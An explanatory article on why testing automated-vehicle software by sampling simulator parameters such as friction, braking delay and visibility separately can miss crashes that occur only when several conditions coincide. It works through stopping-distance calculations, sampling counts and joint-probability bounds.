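# Why marginal coverage of driving parameters misses dangerous joint conditions in traffic simulators

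## What do traffic simulators vary, and what does it mean to cover a parameter?

A traffic simulator is a program that calculates, step by step, how vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians move along a virtual road. Developers of automated vehicles use simulators to test driving software before it drives in real traffic, and often to train it, because road tests are slow and expensive and can hurt people. Simulators differ in how much of the world they reproduce. *Bridging Simulation and Usability* (Abouelazm, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes light programs such as SUMO, which simulate traffic over large areas in a simplified world, from programs such as CARLA, which run on a video-game engine and also produce the camera, radar and lidar data that the driving software must interpret.

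Testers can't simulate every road in every state, so they take a type of situation, let some quantities in it vary between limits, and simulate a selection of the resulting cases. How they select matters because they can test every level of road grip and every braking delay without ever combining a long delay with a slippery road.

### From a description to a run

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) sets out the workflow that much later work follows. Engineers first describe a situation in a sentence, such as a car following a truck around a curve in the right lane of a two-lane motorway. They then turn the description into quantities such as lane width, curve radius and the position of each vehicle along the lane. A quantity that the simulator can set for a run is a *parameter*, and each parameter gets a range of values.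 A *scenario* is the type of situation together with its ranges (Menzel and colleagues call this a "logical scenario"). A *concrete scenario* has one value from every range, and only a concrete scenario can be run.

*Efficient falsification approach for autonomous vehicle validation using a parameter optimisation technique* (2020) gives a smaller example, in which a car drives at 50 to 100 km/h and a pedestrian walks at 1 to 2 metres per second. Choosing one value from each range, such as 60 km/h and 1.1 metres per second, makes a concrete scenario. Adding a pass/fail criterion turns the scenario into a test case, and the obvious criterion here is that the car does not hit the pedestrian. The simulator moves the scene forward in small time steps, while the driving software receives the simulated surroundings and returns steering and braking commands. At the end of the run, the tester checks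 the criterion.

Some engineers pick the values by hand, at the ends of each range and at representative points between. Others draw them at random. In PEGASUS, a German project of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, testers sampled values from parameter distributions, according to *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning* (2018). The CARLA tool that Abouelazm and colleagues built can randomly draw the types of road users, their behaviour and the environmental conditions. It is harder to decide how many runs are enough. In 2018, Menzel and colleagues criticized the existing systematic methods for offering no way to determine meaningful test coverage, and *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the same criticism.

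The limits of the ranges should come from the vehicle's *operational design domain* (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers intend the automated driving system to work. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a local driverless taxi, which performs the whole driving task inside its ODD and need not drive outside it. If the makers exclude snow, the lowest friction values drop out of the range. But an ODD written as a list of separate limits allows every combination of values within them, including combinations that nobody had in mind.

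### Friction, visibility and the parts of a braking delay

Tyre-road friction limits how hard a car can brake or corner. Some simulators store it as a single coefficient, while others use a tyre model with several. For each run, *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) samples new values for three coefficients of the Pacejka formula, a standard equation for tyre forces, to represent different road surfaces. Visibility is the distance at which the sensors can detect an obstacle, and testers change it through fog, rain, darkness or sensor noise. Simulators also vary vehicle mass, the speeds of other road users and the gaps between them. The vehicle model in *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) includes wind and a delayed steering response.

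Braking delay needs more explanation, because in an automated vehicle it is a sum. It runs from the moment an obstacle is there for the sensors to detect until the car decelerates as hard as the software has asked. Tang and colleagues describe the chain in between. Sensors collect data, and a perception module finds the objects in them. A planning module predicts where those objects will go and chooses a path and a speed. A control module converts the plan into a brake command and sends it over the car's internal network to an electronic control unit. Then the hardware has to respond, as pressure builds and the pads close on the discs. So

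delay = sensing + perception + planning + control + actuator response

and a simulator can treat the total as one parameter or give each part its own. In *No More Blind Spots* (2025), whose subject is a walking robot, the height map that the robot sees arrives up to 100 milliseconds late and its motor commands up to 3 milliseconds late. The ratio would be different in a car with hydraulic brakes, but the separation is the same. Some parts resist direct measurement. For *Race to Recovery* (2026), researchers inferred a vehicle's actuator lag by recording a human driver's control inputs, replaying them in simulation, and keeping the values that brought the simulated motion closest to the real one.

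### One parameter at a time, and all of them together

Suppose that rain falls in 20 hours out of 100 and that 40 hours out of 100 are dark. Each figure describes a *marginal distribution*, which gives how often the values of one parameter occur, regardless of the other parameter. Together, the two figures don't determine how many hours are both rainy and dark, which could be anywhere from 0 to 20. Finding that number requires the *joint distribution*, which gives how often each combination of values occurs.

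*Independent randomisation* means drawing each parameter separately, so that the value of one carries no information about another. For friction μ and delay τ the joint distribution is then simply the product of the marginals:

p(μ, τ) = p(μ) · p(τ)

If rain and darkness are independent, the weather figures give 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, or eight wet and dark hours. Many other overlaps are possible, but a tester who draws rain and darkness separately assumes this one, perhaps without realizing it. Menzel and colleagues' definition of a scenario requires parameter ranges but makes probability distributions and correlations between parameters optional. Their example of a correlation is between lane width and curve radius. A scenario file that omits this correlation is still complete, and a sampler that reads it will put wide lanes on tight bends as often as on gentle ones.

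Coverage splits in the same way. *Marginal coverage* is the share of each parameter's own range that the tests have visited. (In conformal prediction, a branch of statistics, the same words mean something else: the probability, averaged over all inputs, that a predicted set contains the true value.) *Joint coverage* is the share of the combinations that the tests have visited. To count either, testers cut each range into bands. Here are four runs, with friction and braking delay each in four bands:

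| Friction | Shortest delays | Second quarter | Third quarter | Longest delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | – | – | – | run 4 |
| Second-highest | – | – | run 3 | – |
| Second-lowest | – | run 2 | – | – |
| Lowest quarter | run 1 | – | – | (crash) |

Every row and every column contains a run, so marginal coverage is 100% for both parameters. Joint coverage is 4 cells out of 16, or 25%. The bottom-right cell represents the *failure region*, the set of parameter combinations in which the vehicle crashes or breaks a stated safety limit. The tests miss the crash because they include the worst friction and the worst delay, but never in the same run.

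A skilled tester would not choose that diagonal, and random draws would not stay on it, but they still reach every row and column much sooner than every cell. Twenty runs with uniform, independent draws have about a 97% chance of reaching all four bands of both parameters, but on average they leave four or five of the sixteen cells empty. Adding visibility as a third parameter, also in four bands, raises the number of cells to 64, yet four well-chosen runs are still enough for full marginal coverage.

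### Domain randomisation

Much of the practice of drawing physical parameters separately comes from robotics, where it is called *domain randomisation* and has worked well. Robots trained in simulation tend to fail on real hardware because the simulator's physics and images are never quite right. Tuning the simulator to match reality is laborious, so domain randomisation instead varies it widely enough that reality looks like one more variation. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea back to the Monte Carlo method of 1949, which computes results by repeated random sampling, and to a 1995 experiment by Jakobi and colleagues, who added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors and then transferred the resulting controller to a real robot.

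The modern form dates from 2017. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector only on crude simulated images with random textures, lights and camera positions. It located real objects on a table to within about 1.5 centimetres. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) randomised the simulated physics to train a robot arm to push a puck to a target. They varied 95 parameters, including the puck's friction (from 0.1 to 5) and the time between the arm's actions, a simple stand-in for latency. They drew each value from its own range. On the real arm, a controller without memory succeeded in about two thirds of trials when trained with randomisation and in none of ten when trained without it. Their best controller succeeded in 89% of trials,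 compared with 29% when it was trained with a fixed time between actions and 48% when it was trained with fixed puck friction.

So latency and friction were worth varying, but the experiment did not need any account of how they vary together. If each of the 95 ranges is cut in half, two runs can visit both halves of every range, but there are 2⁹⁵ combinations of halves, or about 4 × 10²⁸.

*Active Domain Randomization* (2019) describes the standard method. Each parameter has a closed interval, and at the start of every episode the simulator draws a value uniformly from each interval. Together the intervals form a box, and drawing uniformly from the box is equivalent to drawing each parameter independently and uniformly from its own interval. *DR2L* (Niu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) calls this uniform domain randomisation and describes it as the original form; later variants shift the ranges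 during training.

Driving research adopted this recipe. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) write in *How Simulation Helps Autonomous Driving* that the purpose of randomising is to make the simulated parameters cover the real ones. If the range for each parameter is wide enough, every real combination lies somewhere within the ranges, but that doesn't ensure that the draws often land near a given combination. Niu and colleagues, working in SUMO, drew the initial speeds of cars on a five-lane highway from separate uniform ranges, whose bounds moved during training. *Sim2Signal* (2026), a benchmark for traffic-light control, redraws five parameters of driver behaviour, including headway and deceleration, from independent bell curves with the ends cut off. In *SHRED*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) at the company Applied Intuition train simulated road users in episodes drawn from what they call a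 factorized distribution, a product of separate factors. Each vehicle gets coefficients for throttle, steering, acceleration and top speed, each drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1.5. Because the draws are independent, a vehicle with half the normal throttle response is as likely as any other to have one and a half times the normal top speed.

Independent draws can also produce combinations that do not exist in reality. Muratore and colleagues give the example of a stack of cubes. If the size of each cube changes but its position doesn't, the cubes either float apart or overlap. Similarly, a surface's friction is normally at least as high before sliding starts as during sliding, but drawing the two values separately can reverse the order.

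### Training, searching and estimating

Whether sampling each parameter independently is a mistake depends on the purpose. Developers sample parameters to train a driving policy (the program that chooses the car's actions based on its sensor data), to find failures in a finished system, or to estimate how often that system will crash.

Training aims for a policy that performs well on average over the parameter distribution, which the trainer is free to choose. The distribution is judged by how the policy drives afterwards, so it need not be realistic. Tobin and colleagues trained a detector with textures that no real table has, and it worked. Wider variation does not always improve the policy, though. In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025), more variation in friction made the cars slower but kept them closer to the track, and large perturbations of all the vehicle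 parameters at once could lower overall performance. A policy trained with wide variation may also be tested without it. *Race to Recovery* randomises parameters only in training and evaluates with one nominal set, to keep its results comparable.

A search for failures, or *falsification*, succeeds if it finds even one crash at a combination of parameters that can really occur, however rare. Tang and colleagues describe the typical problem as generating critical scenarios that lead to failures such as collisions. The search has to reach the failure region but doesn't have to reproduce real-world frequencies. Drawing each parameter independently may take a very long time to reach that region, or may produce crashes in conditions that never occur on real roads.

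Estimating a crash rate is the demanding case. If F is the failure region and p(x) is the probability with which the combination x occurs on the road, then

P(crash) = Σ p(x), summed over every x in F

The sum becomes an integral if the parameters are continuous. Here p has to be the joint distribution of real traffic. Replacing it with a product of marginals changes the answer, even though the car and the failure region stay the same. The answer therefore depends on correlations that a scenario definition may leave out. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) cites a reported figure for the simulator Gigaflow of more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. This rate applies to the traffic that Gigaflow generated. Applying it to a real street would require showing that the same combinations of conditions occur there about as often.

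## How can three tolerable conditions add up to a crash?

In the grid of friction and delay above, the crash occurred in the cell with the lowest friction and the longest delay. Basic braking physics explains why, and also gives an example with visibility as a third parameter, in which a car avoids a crash under any one or two bad conditions and crashes only under all three.

### Stopping distance

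Suppose that a car is travelling at speed v when an obstacle comes within visibility, at distance S. During the braking delay, written t from here on, the car keeps its speed and covers a distance of v·t. Then it brakes. The road can push back on the tyres with a force of at most μmg, the friction coefficient times the car's weight. Over a braking distance b, this force removes energy μmg·b, and to stop the car it has to remove all the kinetic energy, ½mv². The mass cancels, which leaves b = v²/(2μg), where g is 9.81 m/s². The whole stopping distance is

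d = v·t + v²/(2μg)

and the car hits the obstacle if d > S.

Road engineers use the same reasoning to decide how far ahead drivers must be able to see. Bassan (2018), in *Empirical Modeling of the Relationship Between Decision Sight Distance and Stopping Sight*, gives the standard American values of 2.5 seconds for reaction time and 3.4 m/s² for deceleration. In an automated car, the braking delay replaces the driver's reaction time, so anything that slows the perception software lengthens the stopping distance (*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, 2026).

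The formula assumes that friction stays constant while the car brakes, although real roads have wet and icy patches. It also assumes a level road. On a 5% downhill slope, gravity in effect subtracts 0.05 from μ, which makes the braking distance a seventh longer at μ = 0.4. The formula assumes a straight road too, but on a bend, braking and cornering share the available grip. *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated driving in bad weather, gives this limit as √(aₓ² + a_y²) ≤ μg, where aₓ is the braking deceleration and a_y the sideways acceleration. Finally, the formula assumes that the obstacle stands still and that the car does not steer around it.

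### The eight combinations

In this example, the car drives at 25 m/s (90 km/h). In normal conditions, the delay is 0.5 seconds, the friction coefficient is 0.8 and the visibility is 150 m. The delay can degrade to 1.5 seconds, the friction coefficient to 0.4 and the visibility to 100 m.

| Degraded conditions | Delay (s) | Friction | Visibility (m) | Stopping distance (m) | Room left (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
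| None | 0.5 | 0.8 | 150 | 52 | 98 |
| Delay | 1.5 | 0.8 | 150 | 77 | 73 |
| Friction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 150 | 92 | 58 |
| Visibility | 0.5 | 0.8 | 100 | 52 | 48 |
| Delay and friction | 1.5 | 0.4 | 150 | 117 | 33 |
| Delay and visibility | 1.5 | 0.8 | 100 | 77 | 23 |
| Friction and visibility | 0.5 | 0.4 | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| All three | 1.5 | 0.4 | 100 | 117 | −17 (crash) |

In the last row the car covers 37.5 m before it brakes. It has 62.5 m left and needs almost 80 m. Its speed at impact is

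√(v² − 2μg(S − v·t)) ≈ 11.6 m/s

or about 42 km/h. The car falls short by only about a fifth of its braking distance, but it still has almost half its original speed. Constant braking removes the same amount of energy in every metre, and energy depends on the square of speed, so the speed falls slowly at first and most steeply in the last few metres.

These values are illustrative but plausible. *Real-time Object and Event Detection Service through Computer Vision and Edge Computing* (2025) lists friction coefficients of 0.7 to 0.8 for dry asphalt or concrete and 0.4 to 0.5 for wet. The normal delay is close to that of an emergency-braking system that Bosch engineers Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues simulated in *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025). Their system takes 0.2 seconds to detect another vehicle, 0.12 seconds to apply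 the brakes and, given how fast they assume deceleration builds, another 0.2 seconds to reach full braking.

Only the last combination fails, because it is the only one that uses up the car's whole margin, which is 97.7 m in normal conditions. In the failure condition, friction divides the speed term, delay adds distance, and visibility sets the limit, so at a fixed speed their effects on the margin add up without making each other worse. The longer delay reduces the margin by 25 m, the lower friction by 39.8 m and the poorer visibility by 50 m. The two largest reductions total 89.8 m, so the car can still stop in time under any two of these conditions, but all three total 114.8 m, which is more than the margin.

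A tester who records the room left in each run could therefore use the first four rows to add up the room lost to each condition and predict the crash. If the tester records only "pass" or "fail", the result is seven passes and no warning. Even a test set that contains every pair of degraded values can omit the one combination that fails.

With the other two parameters at their degraded values, the car would stop if friction were at least 0.51, if the delay were at most 0.81 seconds, or if visibility were at least 117 m. So the failure region is one corner of the box of parameter values, bounded by a curved surface. How often real traffic enters that corner depends on the joint distribution of the three parameters.

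### How speed moves the boundary

Setting d equal to S and solving for v gives the highest speed from which the car can stop in time:

v_max = μg · (√(t² + 2S/(μg)) − t)

With all three conditions degraded, the car crashes above 22.7 m/s. With low friction and poor visibility but a normal delay, it crashes above 26.1 m/s. The other two pairs cause a crash above 28.9 and 29.6 m/s, and low friction alone causes one above 32.4 m/s. So none of the eight combinations causes a crash at 22 m/s, but every pair of degraded conditions does at 30 m/s.

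As in the table, only the combination of all three conditions fails at speeds between 22.7 and 26.1 m/s, or roughly 82 to 94 km/h. The example uses 25 m/s because it falls in this range. Small changes to the road can also change which combinations fail. Low friction and poor visibility together leave only 8 m to spare, and on a 5% downhill slope this pair would need about 104 m and fail. A test campaign that fixes the speed and slope covers only one slice of the possible conditions, and that slice may contain no failures.

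### Why not test only the worst corner?

In the formula, a longer delay, lower friction or shorter visibility always makes the outcome worse, so a tester could run only the worst of the eight combinations. If the car stops in that one, it stops in every other combination within the ranges. *Szenario-Optimierung für die Absicherung von automatisierten und autonomen Fahrsystemen* (2019), a German paper on search-based testing, builds a method on this idea. An optimiser looks for the worst-case scenarios, and if the system stays safe in them, the method assumes that it is safe in the rest of the search space.

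For the car in the table this is correct, and one run would expose the crash. Road design relies on similar reasoning. *Probabilistic, Safety-Explicit, Reliability-Based Road Design* (Hassan, 2024) describes current practice as assuming near-worst conditions for most parameters at once. At 25 m/s, the standard values that Bassan gives require 154 m of visible road, more than the 117 m that the car needs with a long delay and low friction. *Revisiting the Design Parameters Related to Stopping Sight Distance* (Megat Johari, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) checked the American values against reaction times and decelerations from recorded crashes and near-crashes, and found current policy relatively conservative. But in fog, drivers cannot see 154 m ahead, even on a road designed to allow it.

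The argument fails once the car responds to the conditions. Suppose its software slows it to 20 m/s when visibility falls below 110 m and otherwise keeps it at 25 m/s. With a long delay and low friction, the car passes the test at the worst corner, because at 20 m/s it needs 81 m to stop and visibility is 100 m. With the same delay and friction but 115 m of visibility, it stays at 25 m/s, needs 117 m to stop and crashes. A tester who tries only the worst corner misses this crash in milder fog.

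Simulated controllers behave in this uneven way. Yang and colleagues built one that adapts its speed and following distance to the road surface and visibility. When the car ahead braked hard to a stop, the smallest time to collision averaged 2.7 seconds on a dry road in daylight and 4.8 seconds on a wet road on a rainy night, so the worse weather was safer by this measure. *SceneFactory* (2026) compares two learned driving policies in simulated traffic. One received weather information and trained partly on wet roads, while the other trained only on dry roads. On a moderately wet road, the weather-aware policy needed a lower peak deceleration to avoid a crash than it did on a dry road, while the other policy needed a higher one. The weather-aware policy still had slightly more collisions in the wet (5.9% against 5.1%), so whether a wet road is more dangerous than a dry one can depend on the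 measure.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) test the assumption most directly in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. They call a driving system *rational* if passing a hard test implies passing every easier one. In their simulations, a car had to merge, change lanes or cross a junction while another vehicle approached and a third stood ahead. Greater distances to these vehicles made the task easier. Five of the eight driving systems passed a harder case and then had a safety failure in an easier one. In the situations where this happened, such failures made up between 1.7% and 7.3% of test cases. The five included all four systems that use end-to-end machine learning, but only one of the four that have separate modules for perception, planning and control. Li and colleagues varied distances, not friction or delay, so their figures don't apply to the braking example, but they do show that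 a tester can't assume a learned controller will be safe in an easier case because it passed a harder one.

A corner can also be too extreme to be informative. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* puts friction on wet or icy asphalt between 0.1 and 0.6. At 0.1, braking from 25 m/s takes 319 m even with no delay. Good and bad cars alike fail such a test unless they have slowed down beforehand. Li and colleagues call it a *false rejection* when the tester blames the driving system for a situation that no system could have handled. They cite a manual analysis of 192 accidents produced by the test-generation tool AV-Fuzzer. The analysis attributed 151 of them to the scripted vehicles around the car.

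Testers could shrink the ranges until the corner is passable, but this may also remove real dangers. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) warns of a similar loss when testers cut continuous ranges into steps, because the combinations that drop out may be rare and critical. A crash at the worst corner shows only that a failure region exists. To learn how far that region extends, and so how much it contributes to the crash rate, testers have to run the cases in between.

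### A car that slows down in fog

The table holds the speed at 25 m/s, but a sensible driver slows down in fog, and so should an automated car. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, a visibility of 100 m and a friction coefficient of 0.4, the formula for v_max gives a safe speed of 22.7 m/s, at which the car would just avoid the crash.

The car's software can only calculate a safe speed if it uses the right value for friction. If it uses 0.8 when the real value is 0.4, it calculates that the car could stop within 100 m of clear road from speeds up to 29.6 m/s. At 25 m/s, it calculates a stopping distance of 77 m, so it doesn't slow the car down. If the car were driving at 29.6 m/s, braking would remove only half its energy before it reached the obstacle, and it would crash at 20.9 m/s, or 75 km/h.

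*Quantile-Physics Hybrid Framework for Safe-Speed Recommendation under Diverse Weather Conditions* (Zhang, Sadek and Qiao, 2026) uses this kind of calculation to recommend speeds on motorways around Buffalo, New York. For every ten-minute window, it calculates the highest speed at which a car can stop within the visible distance, with an extra time gap for safety. The grip and visibility figures come from one weather station on a university campus, but the recommendations cover six motorways. A driver who enters local fog on an icy stretch could therefore get a speed calculated for better conditions.

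Emergency braking systems also normally assume good grip. *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* (Hariharan, Basiri and Singh, 2026) reports that present systems assume a dry road to avoid false alarms. To estimate the effect of this assumption, Zimmermann and colleagues simulated 925 real crashes at German intersections with an emergency braking system added to one of the cars. The system brakes when the distance to the predicted collision equals its calculated stopping distance. Because the calculation assumed full grip, undetected low friction made the system brake too late in 27.7% of the cases.

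The system avoided 36.4% of the crashes. This rose to 62.3% when the engineers supplied the true friction and removed a rule that prevents braking while the driver could still steer clear. Because they made both changes together, the gain cannot be attributed to friction alone. Even with the friction known, in 1.6% of the cases the car needed to start braking while the other vehicle was still hidden from its sensors. Low friction had made the stopping distance longer than the distance the sensors could cover, as in the table.

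### How well can a car estimate its grip?

A car can measure its maximum grip directly only by using nearly all of it. In gentle driving the tyres hardly slip, so the signals from dry and slippery roads look similar. In *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, Ojala (2026) tested eight versions of common methods that estimate friction during the drive. In simulation, their average errors ranged from 0.10 to 0.29. A new method reduced the error to 0.05 by analysing the recording after the drive and using only the moments of high slip. Its estimate comes too late for the car that made the recording but could be used to warn the cars behind it. These figures come from a route with hard braking and sharp steering, and Ojala expects the new method to perform worse in ordinary driving.

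Even the smallest error made during the drive matters in the braking example. If the software estimates a friction coefficient of 0.5 when the true value is 0.4, it allows a speed of 24.8 m/s instead of 22.7 m/s.

Hariharan and colleagues tried to classify road conditions from signals that a cruising car already produces, such as wheel speeds and torques. Their better model recognised 92% of the snow and ice samples and 98% of the dry and damp ones. These results are probably optimistic, because overlapping pieces of the same drive could end up in both the training and the test data. The researchers also left out wet roads, the category that the example's friction of 0.4 falls into. Smoothing the model's output delays detection by about 3 seconds, during which a car at 25 m/s travels about 75 m.

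A camera can judge the surface before the car reaches it, but bad weather may also impair the camera. The estimates of friction and visibility can then both be wrong, and the errors combine much as the three conditions do. Suppose that in the fully degraded case the car drives 7% below its calculated limit as a precaution. It still stops in time if it overestimates only friction or only visibility by 10%, so a tester who checks the two estimators separately would approve both. If it overestimates both by 10%, its calculated limit rises from 22.7 to 25.0 m/s. It then drives at 23.3 m/s, needs 104 m to stop and crashes.

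A controller can receive correct information about the road and still fail to use it. In *SceneFactory-3D*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulated the same traffic at a lane closure repeatedly, changing only the road. When friction fell from 1 to 0.18, the share of vehicles that got through fell by 18%. One of the learned policies received a preview of the friction ahead but did not anticipate the slippery stretch.

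Yang and colleagues tested a controller that adapts to both road friction and visibility against versions that adapted to only one or neither. They ran each version 18 times in each of three conditions, with the car ahead braking hard to a stop in every run. On snow, a version set for dry grip and perfect visibility in all conditions succeeded in only 9 of 18 runs. Adapting to visibility alone did not improve this, while adapting to friction alone brought success in all 18. On a wet road on a rainy night, the friction-only version failed once and the visibility-only version never failed. Only the version that adapted to both succeeded in every run across the three conditions. The snow result is clear, but the case for adapting to visibility rests on a single failed run. In the failed runs, the cars left their lane or lost their heading, but none hit the car ahead. The snow runs all had clear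 air and strong lighting, so no run combined the lowest grip with the poorest visibility.

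## How often does independent sampling reach the dangerous combination?

At 25 m/s, the car in the braking example crashes only if the delay, the friction and the visibility are all degraded. To calculate how often a tester will see that crash, suppose each parameter takes its degraded value in 1% of runs and its normal value in the rest. The 1% is an illustrative figure that makes the arithmetic easy and does not come from road data.

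### Counting the runs

If the sampler draws the three parameters independently, all three are degraded in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of the runs, or one in a million.

That is an average, and a tester who stops after a million runs still has a 37% chance of having missed the combination. If each run has probability p of hitting it, n runs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−np), which drops to 5% when np is about 3. So a 95% chance of hitting the combination at least once takes about 3/p runs, which is 3 million here.

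More generally, if a failure needs k parameters to be degraded at once, each with probability p, independent draws produce it with probability pᵏ. (If the probabilities differ, multiply them.) With p at 1%, every further condition makes the failure a hundred times rarer:

| Conditions that must coincide | Probability per run | Average number in 10,000 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one |
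|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 300 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 30,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 3 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 | 300 million |

A campaign of 10,000 runs would have a 1% chance of including the crash, which occurs when a slippery road, slow braking and poor visibility coincide. The campaign would still look thorough to anyone who checked one parameter at a time, because it would include about 100 runs with each condition.

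If the simulator needs ten seconds of computing per run, 3 million runs would take one machine 347 days but a thousand machines only a little over eight hours. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of search methods, notes that testers can run such draws in parallel because no draw depends on another's result, but that this kind of search can be inefficient when critical scenarios are rare. With a fourth condition, the same thousand machines would need more than a month.

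Estimating the crash rate takes more runs than finding one crash. The relative standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(np), where n is the number of runs and p is the probability of a crash in each run. Three million runs contain three crashes on average, which gives an error of 58%. Reducing it to 10% takes about 100 crashes and therefore 100 million runs. Testers use importance sampling largely to avoid needing so many runs. It draws dangerous cases more often and then weights the results to correct for this.

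Real scenarios have more than three parameters, but the extra ones don't necessarily make this crash harder to find. If the tester also varies the obstacle's colour, which has no effect, the crash still turns up once in a million runs. The exponent k counts only the parameters that have to be bad together. Muratore and colleagues advise developers to start with few randomised parameters, partly because the computation needed to average over all of them grows exponentially with their number. A grid does grow this way, reaching 10⁴⁰ cells for 20 parameters with 100 values each. Random draws avoid this growth if only a few of the parameters matter.

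However, the tester usually doesn't know which few parameters matter. Twenty parameters form 1,140 groups of three. If each parameter is degraded in 1% of runs, about one run in 1,000 has at least three degraded parameters, so the tester will see plenty of bad combinations. But any particular group of three comes up only once in a million runs, and a 95% chance of seeing all 1,140 groups takes about 10 million runs.

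### A design with perfect marginal coverage

To try to improve on plain random draws, a tester can sample from every part of each parameter's range, usually with *Latin hypercube sampling*. *A Comparison of Three Methods for Selecting Values of Input Variables* (McKay, Beckman and Conover, 2000, a reprint of their 1979 article) compares this method with two alternatives. For N runs, the tester divides each parameter's range into N bins of equal probability, draws one value from each bin, and then matches the values of the different parameters at random.

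With N = 100, each degraded state fills exactly one bin, the worst one, because its probability is 1%. The design therefore contains one run on a slippery road, one with slow braking and one in poor visibility. Marginal coverage is 100% for every parameter, whereas 100 plain random runs would reach only about 63 of each parameter's 100 bins.

The three sets of bins combine into 1,000,000 cells, and the design samples 100 of them, or 0.01%. It includes the crash only if the run with the slippery road also has the long delay and the poor visibility. Each of these independently has probability 1 in 100, so the design includes the worst combination with probability 1 in 10,000. For K parameters with N bins each, McKay and colleagues derive the general formula 1/N^(K−1).

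A hundred plain random runs have practically the same chance, because 100 times one in a million is also 1 in 10,000. Perfect marginal coverage therefore doesn't help the tester find this crash. Making a new design each time doesn't help either, because a 95% chance of success takes about 30,000 designs of 100 runs, which is again 3 million runs.

The good reasons for Latin hypercube sampling's popularity concern averages. McKay and colleagues proved that if the output always rises or always falls with each input, the method estimates the average output at least as precisely as random sampling does. They also tested it on a program from reactor-safety research that simulates how a burst water pipe loses pressure. They repeated each design 50 times, using 16 runs over four inputs each time. The Latin hypercube estimates of average pressure varied about a quarter as much as the random ones.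 They were also more precise than estimates from a plan with full but coarse joint coverage, which cut every range in half and ran all 16 combinations of halves.

The theorem applies to the braking example too, since stopping distance always rises with delay and falls with friction. But the method lowers the variance of the estimated crash rate by only about 0.01%. According to McKay and colleagues, the method has an advantage when a few inputs dominate the output, whichever inputs those are, but in the braking example no single input can cause the crash.

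*Improved Multivariate Sampling* (2009) notes that dividing each range into bins makes every variable uniform but does not account for relationships between variables. Statisticians have since found ways to impose chosen correlations on a Latin hypercube, but a tester must first know which correlations to impose.

### A storm with the same marginals

These counts describe the sampler. On the road, the three degradations may have a common cause. Suppose there is a storm 1% of the time, and each degradation has a 50% probability during a storm. The degradations occur independently of each other both during storms and outside them.

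Each degradation should still occur 1% of the time overall, so its probability outside storms, q, has to satisfy

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × q = 0.01

which gives q ≈ 0.00505. Every marginal distribution is now exactly what it was before. An engineer who checked the simulator's friction values against road data, and then did the same for delay and visibility, would find no error. Yet the probability of all three together is

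0.01 × 0.5³ + 0.99 × q³ ≈ 0.00125

or 1 in 800, about 1,250 times the independent value. Almost all of it comes from storms, since the second term is only about 0.00000013. A sampler that first decided whether there was a storm would need about 2,400 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the crash. If the car met a million obstacles in this world, it would crash about 1,250 times, while a simulator with independent draws would predict one crash.

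The effect grows quickly with the strength of the storm, because that probability enters the formula as a cube:

| Probability of each degradation in a storm | All three together | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the storm has no effect) | 1 in 1 million | same |
| 10% | 1 in 93,000 | 11 times |
| 20% | 1 in 12,400 | 81 times |
| 50% | 1 in 800 | 1,250 times |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | 10,000 times |

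An ordinary correlation check can make this dependence look small enough to ignore. With the 50% storm, any two of the degradations occur together in about 0.25% of cases, 25 times the rate under independence, but their correlation coefficient is only about 0.24. Even exact pair frequencies would not determine how often all three occur together. With the pair frequencies here, that probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.25%.

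A simulator does not necessarily reduce road grip when it rains. According to the CARLA simulator's documentation page *1st. World and client*, changing the weather affects only what the cameras see, not the physics. The documentation of Scenic, a language for describing driving scenarios, lists separate CARLA settings for cloud, rain and puddles, each from 0 to 100. A tester who sets rain to 100 therefore gets rainy images with dry-road grip unless they also lower the friction. If a script draws friction independently of the weather, good grip will be as likely in heavy rain as under a clear sky.

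### What the marginals allow

The storm is one of many joint distributions with these marginals. The *Fréchet bounds*, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, give the whole range of possibilities. For three events with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃,

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2) ≤ P(all three) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, p₃)

The upper bound holds because all three events cannot occur together more often than the rarest of them occurs. The lower bound comes from adding the probabilities that each event does not occur. If the sum is less than 1, the probability that all three occur together must be at least 1 minus the sum. With three events at 1% each, the sum is 2.97, so the three might never occur together. The marginals therefore allow any joint probability from 0 to 1%.

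The independent value of 0.0001% is almost at the bottom of this range. It is too low by a factor of 10,000 if the three degradations always occur together, and too high by at most one crash per million encounters if they never do. For rare conditions, wrongly assuming independence can therefore underestimate the risk by much more than it can overestimate it. The two possible errors are closer in size for common conditions. In the earlier example of rain and darkness, independence gave 8 hours, and anything from 0 to 20 was possible.

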